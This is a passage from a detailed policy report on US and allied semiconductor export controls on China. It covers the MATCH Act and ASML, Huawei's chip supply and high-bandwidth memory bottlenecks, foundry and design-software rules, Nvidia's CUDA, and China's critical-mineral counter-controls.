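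Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. The Commerce Department would have to apply the controls to foreign companies itself if those governments did not act and American officials found that diplomacy had failed and further delay would materially harm national security. The Senate version allows one extension of up to 90 days, and the House version gives 240 days in all. If the president signed the bill on December 31, the 150-day deadline would fall at the end of May 2027 and the 240-day deadline at the end of August.

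The Commerce Department would use the foreign direct product rule. Besides this legal claim, the United States has practical leverage. For example, the light sources in ASML's scanners come from its San Diego subsidiary, Cymer. An ally's own rules would satisfy the law only if they had the same effect as the American ones, and the House text forbids using its waiver to accept anything weaker.

The House committee had argued for faster action because controls that take a year or more to update give China time to get around them. The Amuse on X newsletter counters that a fixed deadline would leave Trump less to bargain with. It cites the Dutch decision in 2024 to take over licensing of the two older scanners, which came after American pressure and without a law from Congress. But that example also supports the bill's sponsors, since Chinese orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled while the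 governments were coordinating.

### Objections in Europe and Japan

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding what a Dutch company may sell. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said on a visit to Beijing in November that the government aimed to stop the bill from passing. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, though Congress may have voted by then.

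The Netherlands accepts that some sales need restricting but prefers to decide them case by case. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) also reports a complaint that American policy is inconsistent, because the United States wants to stop Dutch companies from selling China the tools to make AI chips while it licenses American companies to sell China the chips themselves. The complaint is fair, although few of the licensed chips have reached China.

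The European Union supports the Dutch. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies must settle export controls by negotiation, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. In the same article, a senior European official said that the White House had answered complaints by calling the bill an initiative of Congress. The bill could also affect the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf, which supply ASML with optics and lasers, according to UA.News, citing Politico.

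Japan's concern is more commercial. China provided 44% of Tokyo Electron's revenue in 2024, a larger share than it provided of ASML's, and CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* counts the Japanese lithography companies Nikon and Canon among the bill's main targets. A ban would treat Japanese and American toolmakers more equally, but only by taking business from the Japanese companies.

ASML's estimated losses are large but not ruinous. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said a complete ban on servicing in China could reduce revenue by 14% to 15% and operating income by 16% to 17%. JPMorgan estimated that the bill could cut forecast revenue for 2028 by 10%. In July 2024 Dassen told investors that ASML's long-term sales forecasts depended on world demand for wafers, regardless of where they were made. If he is right, orders from Taiwan, South Korea or the United States would replace some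 of the lost Chinese orders, but not the lost service income from machines already in China.

Blocking China from buying new DUV scanners would also hurt buyers of ordinary chips. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it could not expand that production without new scanners. The restriction would affect older memory chips too, during a shortage that the industry hopes new Chinese supply will ease.

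### Could China keep the machines running?

A sales ban alone would take a long time to have much effect. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV scanners for three years of expansion. Much of the bill's early effect would therefore come from the ban on servicing, and experts disagree about how large that effect would be.

Bernstein's analysts think the bill would make maintenance almost impossible and could freeze China's advanced chipmaking at its present level, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*. IO+ estimates that yields would decline 12 to 18 months after maintenance stops. ChinaTalk cites experts who expect the machines to stop working within a year, but it doubts their prediction. Most of the engineers who maintain the machines are Chinese, hired locally by ASML, Tokyo Electron or their subcontractors.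 If the foreign companies left, Chinese factories could hire these engineers at higher pay.

Parts are a harder problem because the laser that produces a DUV scanner's light wears out, and replacements usually come from Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese firm, might be able to supply substitutes, and an unofficial trade in copied parts already exists. The bill's wording also leaves some doubt about whether Gigaphoton could keep delivering lasers for a scanner that ASML would be barred from servicing. ChinaTalk expects an administration to enforce no more than it has to.

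The House committee predicted that advanced production would "grind to a halt" without foreign tools and services. American controls partly test this prediction. American toolmakers have needed a license to service advanced Chinese factories since 2022, yet SMIC still makes 7-nanometer chips, so there is little reason to expect a halt within months. But SMIC could turn to Japanese or Chinese suppliers for many etching and deposition machines, while it has no comparable alternative to ASML. It is therefore plausible that losing foreign lithography tools and services would halt advanced production over several years.

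Output of advanced chips would probably fall first. A scanner whose alignment error grows from 2 to 4 nanometers can still make 28-nanometer chips, but it will ruin many more 7-nanometer ones. Chinese engineers could therefore keep most machines running and still lose much of the output that matters for AI. A pseudonymous lithography expert quoted by Hindustan Times warns that if ASML left China, its machines might pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to build scanners. Aishengna could then hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data.

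### Did the controls speed up China's toolmakers?

Dassen argues that the MATCH Act would push China to develop competing technology faster, and critics say the same of the existing controls. The CSIS study, the most careful test of that claim, finds that China's effort to replace foreign tools began well before the controls. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology, and a 2015 official roadmap set targets for particular machines, including a Chinese immersion scanner by 2025 and an EUV scanner by 2030. The toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, a year before the broad American controls.

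China has also advanced fastest in industries where the United States imposed no such controls. It dominates production of solar cells and the machines that make them, although American companies were free to sell it those machines. Its electric-car industry grew with help from Tesla, which trained local suppliers and workers who later went to competitors. A 2024 Bernstein review found China likely to beat its 2015 targets for chip design and manufacturing but at risk of missing those for chipmaking equipment.

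This comparison cannot show that controls slow China down, because Washington restricts the hardest technologies and slow progress there may reflect their difficulty. CSIS itself concludes that complexity predicts progress better than controls do. But the comparison does weaken the claim that China would have tried much less hard if it could have bought foreign tools freely. Research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers also grew somewhat more slowly after 2021, when a boom caused by the controls should have shown up. That figure excludes Huawei's equipment companies, which publish no accounts.

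The critics have a better argument about customers than about government money. A new toolmaker needs factories that will try its machines, put up with failures and report what went wrong. Chinese chipmakers had little reason to do this for domestic toolmakers while they could buy from Applied Materials. In April 2018 Washington cut off the phone company ZTE from American chips. The next year, YMTC began an effort to remove American technology from its supply chain, with more than 800 people from YMTC and its suppliers working on it full time. No significant American controls applied to YMTC then, but fear of future ones was enough for it to form new partnerships with Chinese toolmakers.

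Recent figures fit this account. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, the period of the tightest controls. China also increased subsidies, launching a third national chip fund of about $48 billion in 2024. Some of the increase in local share may also come from foreign companies selling less after Chinese buyers had stockpiled for years. For example, if foreign sales fell from 40 machines a year to 30 while Chinese toolmakers kept selling 10, the local share would rise from 20% to 25%.

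The controls probably helped Chinese toolmakers find customers, especially in etching and deposition, where ChinaTalk judges their technology to be at or near the level needed for advanced chips. Loosening the controls now would not necessarily slow those toolmakers down. YMTC acted out of fear of what Washington might do next, and a promise to sell freely could not remove that fear. CSIS concludes that half measures are the worst choice, because they give China nearly the full incentive to replace foreign tools while still letting it buy many of them. The House committee makes a similar case for a broad ban, which would force China to replace every kind of machine at once. A broad ban would also give Chinese toolmakers their whole home market, a drawback that the committee treats too lightly.

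### China's own scanners

Chinese companies are furthest behind in lithography, so it largely determines how long the controls can last. The House committee found that China had no commercially viable immersion scanner by October 2025, so the country was set to miss the roadmap's target for that year. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the oldest Chinese scanner maker, has a model called the SSA/800-10W, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm in 2026 that any factory used it in production.

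A newer company, Yuliangsheng, has reportedly built a DUV prototype that SMIC has been testing. Yuliangsheng belongs to SiCarrier, a state-owned toolmaker that works closely with Huawei. Its prototype could matter sooner than any EUV machine, because a reliable Chinese immersion scanner would let SMIC add 7-nanometer capacity even if the MATCH Act cut off supplies from ASML. But China is still far from having the hundreds of scanners it would need, each aligning exposures to within a couple of nanometers all day, and it is particularly weak in optics. ASML gets its optics from Zeiss and has said that it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss could not supply them for a long period.

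Work on EUV is at an earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

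## Memory, contract manufacturing and design software

A reliable Chinese scanner would let SMIC make more dies, but in 2025 Huawei already had more dies than it could turn into finished AI chips, because it was short of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds data to them. The United States did not restrict HBM until December 2024, more than two years after its first broad controls on AI chips.

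### Why an AI chip needs HBM

To make HBM, a company thins ordinary memory dies, stacks eight or more of them and connects them through thousands of tiny metal-filled holes in the silicon. A packaging firm then places the stacks next to the logic die on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon with dense wiring. In its September 2026 report *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI explains that these short, numerous connections carry far more data than wiring on a circuit board.

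Huawei sells its newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, in two versions with the same logic die and different memory. The 950DT uses HBM and reads data at 4,000 GB/s, as fast as Nvidia's H20. The 950PR probably uses a cheaper kind of memory and reads only 1,600 GB/s. The 950PR is still useful for reading a user's prompt, because a chip can process many words of the prompt each time it reads the model's parameters, but it is much slower at writing the answer, which a model produces one piece at a time.

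### What the December 2024 rule stopped

The rule requires a license to export to China any HBM stack with a bandwidth of more than 2 GB/s per square millimeter of its area. HBM2E, which dates from 2020, has a bandwidth of about 460 GB/s and a stack area of about 110 square millimeters, or 4.2 GB/s per square millimeter. The limit therefore covered every kind of HBM in production at the time, including Korean HBM, to which US law applies through the foreign direct product rule.

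BIS also restricted machines for making HBM in China. One entry covers etchers that cut through the silicon at more than 7 micrometers a minute, making holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. BIS chose these figures to cover mass production of stacked chips without covering older kinds of packaging.

The HBM limit does not cover memory inside a finished AI chip, because BIS judges such a chip by its processor. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H20, which has 96 gigabytes of HBM, to China until the separate restriction of April 2025. Nvidia reportedly shipped a million H20s to China in 2024, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Together they held as much memory as 750,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which have 128 gigabytes each.

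Exempting finished chips makes sense because BIS already controls them by speed, but smugglers could exploit the exemption. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) describe how CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached. Buyers presumably wanted only the memory. Patel and colleagues say they told officials about the trade in January 2025 and believe it has stopped.

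A narrower BIS exception lets chip designers send some slower HBM to packaging plants in China without a license, as long as they ship it directly rather than through a distributor. Unless the packaging firm is American or from an allied country, it must return the finished chips to the exporter, which counts the memory stacks in them. If more than 1% are missing, the exporter has to resolve the discrepancy before shipping more, or report it to BIS within 60 days.

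The controls came too late to prevent stockpiling, a delay that CSIS called "an egregious failure with strategic consequences." Bloomberg reported the American plan in August 2024, four months before BIS published the rule, and BIS then gave companies until December 31 to comply. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sold 11.4 million stacks directly to China, 7 million of them in the last month. Samsung had memory to spare because it had failed to get its memory into the leading Western AI chips. Including stacks from other suppliers, China got about 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910C chips, which need eight each.

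### More dies than memory

Huawei's 910C combines two of the dies that the earlier 910B used singly. The same number of dies therefore yields half as many chips, each needing twice as much memory. Huawei's output can look twice as large when counted in dies rather than finished chips, so counting finished chips can exaggerate a die shortage.

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. They expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 chips, including some with dies from TSMC, because it lacked the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for more. They also say that Huawei could have shipped 1.175 million chips with enough HBM, which implies a smaller shortfall than their die estimate does. For 2026, when they thought the stockpile of foreign HBM would be gone, they expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to supply about 2 million stacks,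 enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

CSIS's figures for SMIC support the idea that memory was the tighter limit. In early 2025, CSIS's sources said that SMIC aimed to process 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers by the end of the year. About 80 of Huawei's dies fit on a wafer, and roughly 20% of those dies worked.

**50,000 × 80 × 20% = 800,000 working dies a month**

Those dies would make 400,000 910Cs, of which about 300,000 would survive packaging. SMIC would not devote all its capacity to Huawei's AI chips, because it also makes phone processors and has other customers. But if it did, one month's dies would use up the memory that CXMT could supply in a year.

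Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM. That is probably too high for SMIC alone. At the yields CSIS gives, SMIC's whole 7-nanometer capacity would produce about 3.6 million a year, so reaching 5 million would take better yields or new factories. In the 2025 trade talks, Chinese officials asked Washington to loosen its controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines, which is further evidence that HBM was the main constraint.

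Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that it made 1.5 million, which is also how many Huawei reportedly expected to ship. Huawei exceeded the forecast because it designed a chip that did not need high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Memory other than HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
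| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of these chips have slow memory, and another third depend on foreign HBM that Epoch AI expects to run out by the end of the year. Only 16% use Chinese HBM. The forecast by Patel and colleagues was therefore nearly right about Chinese HBM but wrong about how many chips Huawei could sell without it.

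### CXMT's attempt to replace foreign HBM

CXMT is already a large maker of ordinary memory, with 10% of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, the fourth-largest share, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. It has had much more trouble with HBM. At the end of August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type that brings in most HBM revenue worldwide. In late October, Reuters reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and planned to start limited production within two months.

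Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E chips work, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader. Stacking helps explain the gap, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer in an eight-layer stack independently has a 95.6% chance of surviving, about 70% of stacks work. If each layer has an 84% chance, only 25% do. CXMT could therefore greatly improve its output by making each step slightly more reliable.

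In tests, CXMT's memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, and a Reuters source expects it to cost more than foreign HBM3E. CXMT is going ahead because its customers have few alternatives. HBM bought through unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, and Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers have raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50%.

In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei had not named the maker of the HBM in the chips it was shipping. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may therefore be too high, unless CXMT and XMC supplied more of an older type of HBM than is publicly known.

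CXMT could expand quickly once it solves these problems. SemiAnalysis, cited by Epoch AI, estimates the company's HBM capacity at 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Even then, HBM would be a minority of its memory production. Mass production of HBM3E could begin in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a wafer and finishing the AI chip, so much of the memory from new production lines would not reach customers until 2028.

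The equipment controls slow this expansion less than they could. Patel and colleagues found in September 2025 that CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of tools and could still buy advanced machines from Japanese suppliers to cut the holes. It could also use older machines to bond the layers, with some loss of speed, or leave the stacking to Chinese packaging firms such as JCET. Patel and colleagues considered it a serious mistake that BIS had not put CXMT on the Entity List. The MATCH Act would restrict equipment for all of CXMT's factories, but the five companies it names do not include JCET or other packaging firms.

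### How TSMC made dies for Huawei

Huawei got most of the dies for its 2024 and 2025 AI chips from TSMC, although US rules had barred TSMC from supplying it since 2020. Huawei placed the orders through other companies. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die, though Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. The US government then ordered TSMC to stop making AI chips at 7 nanometers or below for Chinese customers.

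Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies. SemiAnalysis puts the number at 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. The table shows how many chips each total would yield if Huawei used all the dies for 910Cs and lost a quarter of the chips in packaging, the loss rate CSIS's sources reported.

| Estimate | Dies | 910Cs before packaging | Working 910Cs |
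|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 2 million | 1 million | 750,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 2.9 million | 1.45 million | about 1.09 million |

TSMC could have asked more questions, but a foundry cannot easily tell what a customer's chip is for. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) notes that a foundry cannot readily determine a chip's speed from its design file, and that some contracts bar the foundry from analyzing the file. Since 2023, BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A customer could avoid meeting those criteria by ordering dies with 40 billion transistors each and hiring another company to join two of them and add the memory.

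### The foundry rules of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, BIS reversed the burden of proof. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip made at 16 nanometers or below is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise. BIS chose tests that a foundry can check, since it knows which process it used and can get the transistor count of the finished chip from the packaging firm. There were originally three ways to overcome the presumption:

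- BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer qualifies as "authorized."
- The foundry packages the chip outside China and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging firm approved by BIS confirms the same.

Authorized designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries, have no Chinese parent, and agree to supply the foundry with information that it passes on to BIS. BIS does not have to vet them first. They originally had to apply for full approval by April 13, 2026, after which an applicant could remain authorized for only 180 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, partly because the agency needed more time to process applications. For almost two years, therefore, designers have been able to become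 authorized without being vetted.

CSIS also pointed out that even an approved designer might secretly order dies for Huawei if the profits were large enough. Foundries check the designer's status, so they would have little reason to suspect such an order.

The November 2026 rule that limits renting chips also closes the two routes based on transistor counts to many designers. According to National Law Review (2026), the change covers designers that are located, or have a parent company, in China or another restricted country. It also covers those with the same ties to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, where the rule requires licenses for most chip shipments. These designers generally need BIS's approval, authorized status or a license to have an advanced chip made abroad, even if it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

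This makes it harder to set up a front company in Singapore. It may also affect phone chips, because the Chinese phone makers Xiaomi and Oppo have had their own processors made at TSMC, according to Patel and colleagues. If BIS refused them licenses, they might turn to SMIC, where their orders would compete with Huawei's AI chips for the same machines. That would slow Huawei only if SMIC's capacity, rather than the supply of HBM, were limiting its AI chip production at the time.

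Losing TSMC took well over a year to affect Huawei's supply, because Huawei could draw on the dies it already had. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected these to run out within nine months. They also believed that Huawei was still getting networking chips and data-center processors from TSMC through front companies, which left more of SMIC's capacity for AI chips.

SMIC is now the main replacement, and Huawei has changed its designs to suit it. Each of the two dies in the 910C measures about 665 square millimeters. Epoch AI reports that the Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 square millimeters instead, probably because small dies are less likely to contain a defect. If defects fall randomly across a wafer, then:

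**Share of working dies = e^(−defects per square centimeter × die area in square centimeters)**

A yield of 20% on the larger die implies about 0.24 defects per square centimeter. At the same defect density, 38% of the smaller dies would work. A wafer would produce about 50 good small dies instead of 16 good large ones, and nearly twice as much working silicon. The 950 uses a newer SMIC process, so its defect rate may differ.

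### What design software does

Engineers design a chip by writing code that describes what it should do. One program turns the code into a network of standard circuits, and another places the circuits and routes the wires between them. Other programs check that signals arrive on time and that the layout follows the foundry's manufacturing rules. An undetected error can delay the chip by months, because the foundry may have to make it again.

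Synopsys and Cadence sell tools for nearly all of these steps. The third large supplier, Siemens EDA, is based in the US but has a German parent, and is strongest in the final checks. The three companies together held more than 70% of the Chinese market in early 2025. Foundries work with them to prepare tools for each new process, so a rival needs the foundries' cooperation as well as good software.

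In August 2022, BIS restricted design software for the next kind of transistor, gate-all-around. A transistor's gate switches the current on and off. In most chips made at 16 nanometers or below, the gate covers three sides of the channel that carries the current. In the new type, it surrounds the channel, which reduces leakage and allows smaller transistors. Samsung began making such chips in 2022 and TSMC in 2025. SMIC, still near 7 nanometers, had no use for the software. The control therefore had little effect on Chinese factories, but made it harder for Chinese designers to prepare for the new transistor or have such chips made abroad.

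### Five weeks without American design software

In late May 2025, BIS wrote to the three suppliers requiring licenses for a much wider range of design software exported to China. Synopsys told its staff there to stop sales and services. BIS withdrew the requirement in early July.

A ban on design software can take effect gradually even when sales stop at once. Customers usually need a digital key to use the software, and must renew it. In December 2024 BIS clarified that a key needs an export license whenever the software does, even if the customer already uses the software. A Chinese designer could therefore keep working until its key expired, although it would lose updates and support sooner. Factories could also keep making chips that were already designed. Five weeks was too short to have a measurable effect on China's computing power.

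Washington had imposed the software controls as part of a trade dispute, and it lifted them as part of a deal to restart mineral shipments after China restricted rare earths in April. Keeping the controls would also have cost the suppliers revenue, since China accounted for about 12% of Cadence's revenue in 2024 and about 16% of Synopsys's. China also had leverage over Synopsys, which needed Chinese regulators to approve its $35 billion purchase of the engineering software company Ansys. They approved it less than two weeks after the controls ended.

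The short ban does not show whether a long one would work. Huawei's experience is more informative, because the company has been on the Entity List since 2019 and has still designed the 910B, the 910C and the 950. It has not fully explained how. It may have used older copies of design software, unlicensed software or its own programs. In 2023 it said that it and Chinese partners had developed design tools for chips at 14 nanometers and above. A smaller company without Huawei's engineers would probably have struggled more.

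Chinese suppliers can replace some American design tools, but not the full set needed for the most advanced processors. The largest supplier, Empyrean, is strong in software for display panels and analog chips, which handle continuous signals such as sound. The controls on chipmaking equipment make the suppliers' task easier, because their tools only need to handle designs that Chinese factories can make. If SMIC stays near 7 nanometers for years, local software companies will have time to catch up with it. A lasting ban on American design software would therefore do the most harm to chip designers that still hope to use TSMC, and the foundry rules already restrict those designers.

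### Nvidia's CUDA

Chinese AI companies also depend on a different kind of American software. Nvidia's CUDA is a set of programming tools and ready-made code for running calculations on its chips. Developers have built on CUDA for nearly two decades, so a company that leaves it has to solve many problems that CUDA already solves for free. Huawei's alternative, CANN, came out in 2018. CSIS cites a 2024 Financial Times report in which Huawei employees called it "difficult and unstable to use."

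Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Because of such problems, Huawei's chips deliver less in practice than their specifications suggest. The problems may shrink with time, but fixing them is slow. CSIS estimates that when Google moved its own AI work from Nvidia's chips to chips it had designed itself, the change took two to three years to produce significant results.

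Banning Nvidia's chips weakens this dependence by giving Chinese developers a reason to do that work. A company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips must adapt its programs to Huawei's, and each problem it reports or fixes makes CANN better for the next user. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers may help Huawei more openly than American ones would, since many already publish their models and want a strong domestic industry. DeepSeek could contribute a lot because it has programmed Nvidia's chips in a lower-level language than CUDA, one that most AI researchers never use.

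This process is still at an early stage. Chinese companies use Nvidia's chips when they can get them, including by smuggling or renting them. They can also train a model on Nvidia's hardware and run it on Huawei's. Patel and colleagues note that Anthropic offered Claude 4 on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so a company that uses CUDA for training does not have to use Nvidia's chips for everything else.

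Supporters of selling China more chips argue that the sales would keep its developers on CUDA. That argument is weaker while the memory shortage limits how many good chips Huawei can supply, since most Chinese developers could not switch to them. The argument will become stronger if CXMT learns to make HBM in volume.

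## Critical minerals and China's counter-controls

The United States and its allies control most of the chokepoints in chips, tools, memory and design software, but China controls those in minerals. It dominates production of several metals that chipmakers need in small amounts, and since 2023 it has restricted their export, mostly in response to American controls and tariffs. Washington has few such minerals to withhold in return. No American company has produced gallium from ore since 1987, and none mined natural graphite in 2025.

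### What chipmakers and data centers use the minerals for

A processor like Nvidia's H200 consists mainly of silicon and copper and contains only small amounts of the minerals that China restricts. AI hardware depends on those minerals mostly through the machines that make the chips and the other equipment in data centers.

Yttrium, one of the 17 metals called rare earths, is among the hardest to replace. An etcher cuts patterns into a wafer with plasma, an electrically charged gas. The plasma would also eat away the machine's walls, so toolmakers coat the inside with yttrium oxide, which resists it. Factories must replace the coated parts as they wear out. In *Yttrium*, a chapter of the US Geological Survey's (USGS) annual review of mineral supplies, Johnston (2026) finds that other elements generally cannot directly replace yttrium in electronics.

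Other rare earths go into permanent magnets. Neodymium makes a magnet strong, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps it strong when it gets hot. These magnets are used in the motors that position wafers in a scanner and in the hard disks and cooling fans in data centers. Scandium, another rare earth, matters more for the radio chips in phones than for AI processors.

Manufacturers combine gallium with arsenic to make lasers for optical links, and with nitrogen to make power supplies that waste less electricity. Germanium goes into the optical fiber that connects servers, and chipmakers add traces of it to some transistors. Antimony makes plastics and circuit boards less flammable. Graphite goes into the lithium-ion batteries that many data centers use for backup power.

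AI hardware therefore needs yttrium and magnets most, followed by germanium and gallium. Antimony and graphite matter less, because manufacturers can use other flame retardants and data centers can use other kinds of backup power.

Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, estimates that American companies consumed only 19 metric tons of gallium in 2025 and that the country imported $15 million worth of the metal. Chipmakers need so little that they can afford almost any price, so the controls do serious harm only when chipmakers cannot get gallium at all.

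### Mining and refining

The table gives USGS estimates for 2025. Companies extract gallium as a byproduct of processing aluminum ore, and the gallium share is for the impure metal they first produce.

| Mineral | China's share of world production | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 99% | Small output in Japan and Russia; idle plants elsewhere |
| Germanium | Largest producer, share unknown | Refiners and recyclers in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Russia and the United States |
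| Antimony (mined) | 36% | Russia 29%, Tajikistan 20% |
| Natural graphite (mined) | 82% | Madagascar, Tanzania, Brazil, Mozambique |
| Rare earths (mined) | 69% | United States 13%, Australia 7% |

China's share of rare-earth mining understates its hold on the supply chain. In 2024, China mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets but refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). It also makes about 94% of rare-earth magnets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*.

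Refining is difficult because the rare earths occur together and are almost identical chemically. A refinery dissolves the ore in acid and mixes the solution with an oily solvent that absorbs some of the elements slightly more readily than others. Each round of mixing separates them only a little, so the liquid has to pass through hundreds of tanks before one element is pure. Keeping all the tanks in balance is harder than building them and takes experience, most of which is in China. The United States mined 51,000 tons of rare earths in 2025 but had no fully commercial plant that could separate yttrium.

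The World Economic Forum (2025) found that antimony refineries outside China could process more than 60,000 tons a year but stood partly idle for lack of ore, while China imported over 65% of its antimony concentrate. New mines outside China would therefore weaken its position in antimony, but new rare earth mines would do little without new refineries.

### Chinese controls from 2023 to 2025

In August 2023, China began to require licenses for exports of gallium and germanium. A license requirement can reduce trade without a ban because officials can delay or refuse applications. Tolcin (2026), in *Germanium*, reports that in the first nine months of each year, China exported 36,656 kilograms of germanium metal in 2023, 18,787 in 2024 and 7,520 in 2025. China also banned exports of its rare-earth refining technology in 2023, which made it harder for other countries to build their own refineries.

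In December 2024, a day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, China announced a ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. It also tightened reviews of graphite sales to American buyers and banned all exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to the American military.

In April 2025, China responded to President Trump's tariffs by requiring licenses to export seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The rules applied to every foreign buyer. Some European suppliers had to halt production temporarily, and Japanese carmakers slowed their assembly lines, according to DevelopmentAid's *Top 10 countries by rare earth elements production*.

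China announced its broadest measures on October 9, 2025, ten days after BIS issued its Affiliates Rule on companies owned by listed firms. It added five more rare earths to its control list, along with certain industrial diamonds and battery materials. It also claimed control over rare-earth products that foreign companies make and sell outside China. It had never done this before, according to Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025).

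### How China copied the American rules

*Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) set out China's rules for foreign-made goods. They resemble the American foreign direct product rule, Affiliates Rule and de minimis rule. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product needs an American license if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value.

| What the rule covers | United States | China, October 2025 |
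|---|---|---|
| Foreign goods made with the country's technology | Chips made with American technology, software or equipment | Listed rare-earth products made with Chinese rare-earth technology |
| Foreign goods containing the country's materials or parts | Usually more than 25% of the value, for goods going to China | 0.1% or more of the value |
| Companies owned by listed firms | At least 50% owned by listed firms, adding their stakes together | Subsidiaries at least 50% owned by a listed parent |

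The content rule covered magnets, parts containing magnets, and sputtering targets, the blocks of metal from which a deposition machine knocks off atoms to coat a wafer. A German company that makes a $2,000 motor using dysprosium from China would need Beijing's permission to sell it to an American toolmaker if the dysprosium cost $2 or more. Guidance attached to the notice applied the same test to finished products built from such parts. A $400 million EUV scanner would be covered only if it contained at least $400,000 worth of the listed rare earths, which is unlikely. But a replacement motor for the same scanner could easily be covered if shipped on its own.

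The ministry said it would normally reject export applications for military uses. It would decide case by case on exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometers or below, memory chips with 256 layers or more, or the equipment to produce either, and on exports for research on AI with potential military uses. China could thus have slowed supplies to TSMC, Samsung and Micron without formally banning them.

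The rules would track the materials by requiring each seller to declare to the next buyer how much controlled Chinese content a product contained. Chinese officials could not easily inspect a factory in Germany, but they could cut off its supply of dysprosium. BIS also relies on foreign companies' fear of losing access to American goods. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) noted that the Chinese rules differed in purpose from the American ones, because they covered a wide range of commercial goods whether or not those goods mattered for national security.

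The provisions on foreign-made goods were due to take effect on December 1, 2025. China suspended them before that date, so nobody knows how well it could have enforced them.

### Effects on prices, shipments and factories

The controls raised prices very unevenly.

| Material | Earlier price | Later prices |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium, US imports, per kg | $439 (2024) | $580 (2025) |
| Germanium metal, Europe, per kg | $1,392 (2023) | $5,380 (October 2025) |
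| Antimony, per pound | $9.80 (August 2024) | $27.50 (June 2025); $14.50 in the US (June 2026) |
| Yttrium oxide, Europe, per kg | about $6 (January 2025) | $270 (late 2025) |
| Flake graphite, US imports, per ton | $1,050 (2024) | $1,000 (2025) |

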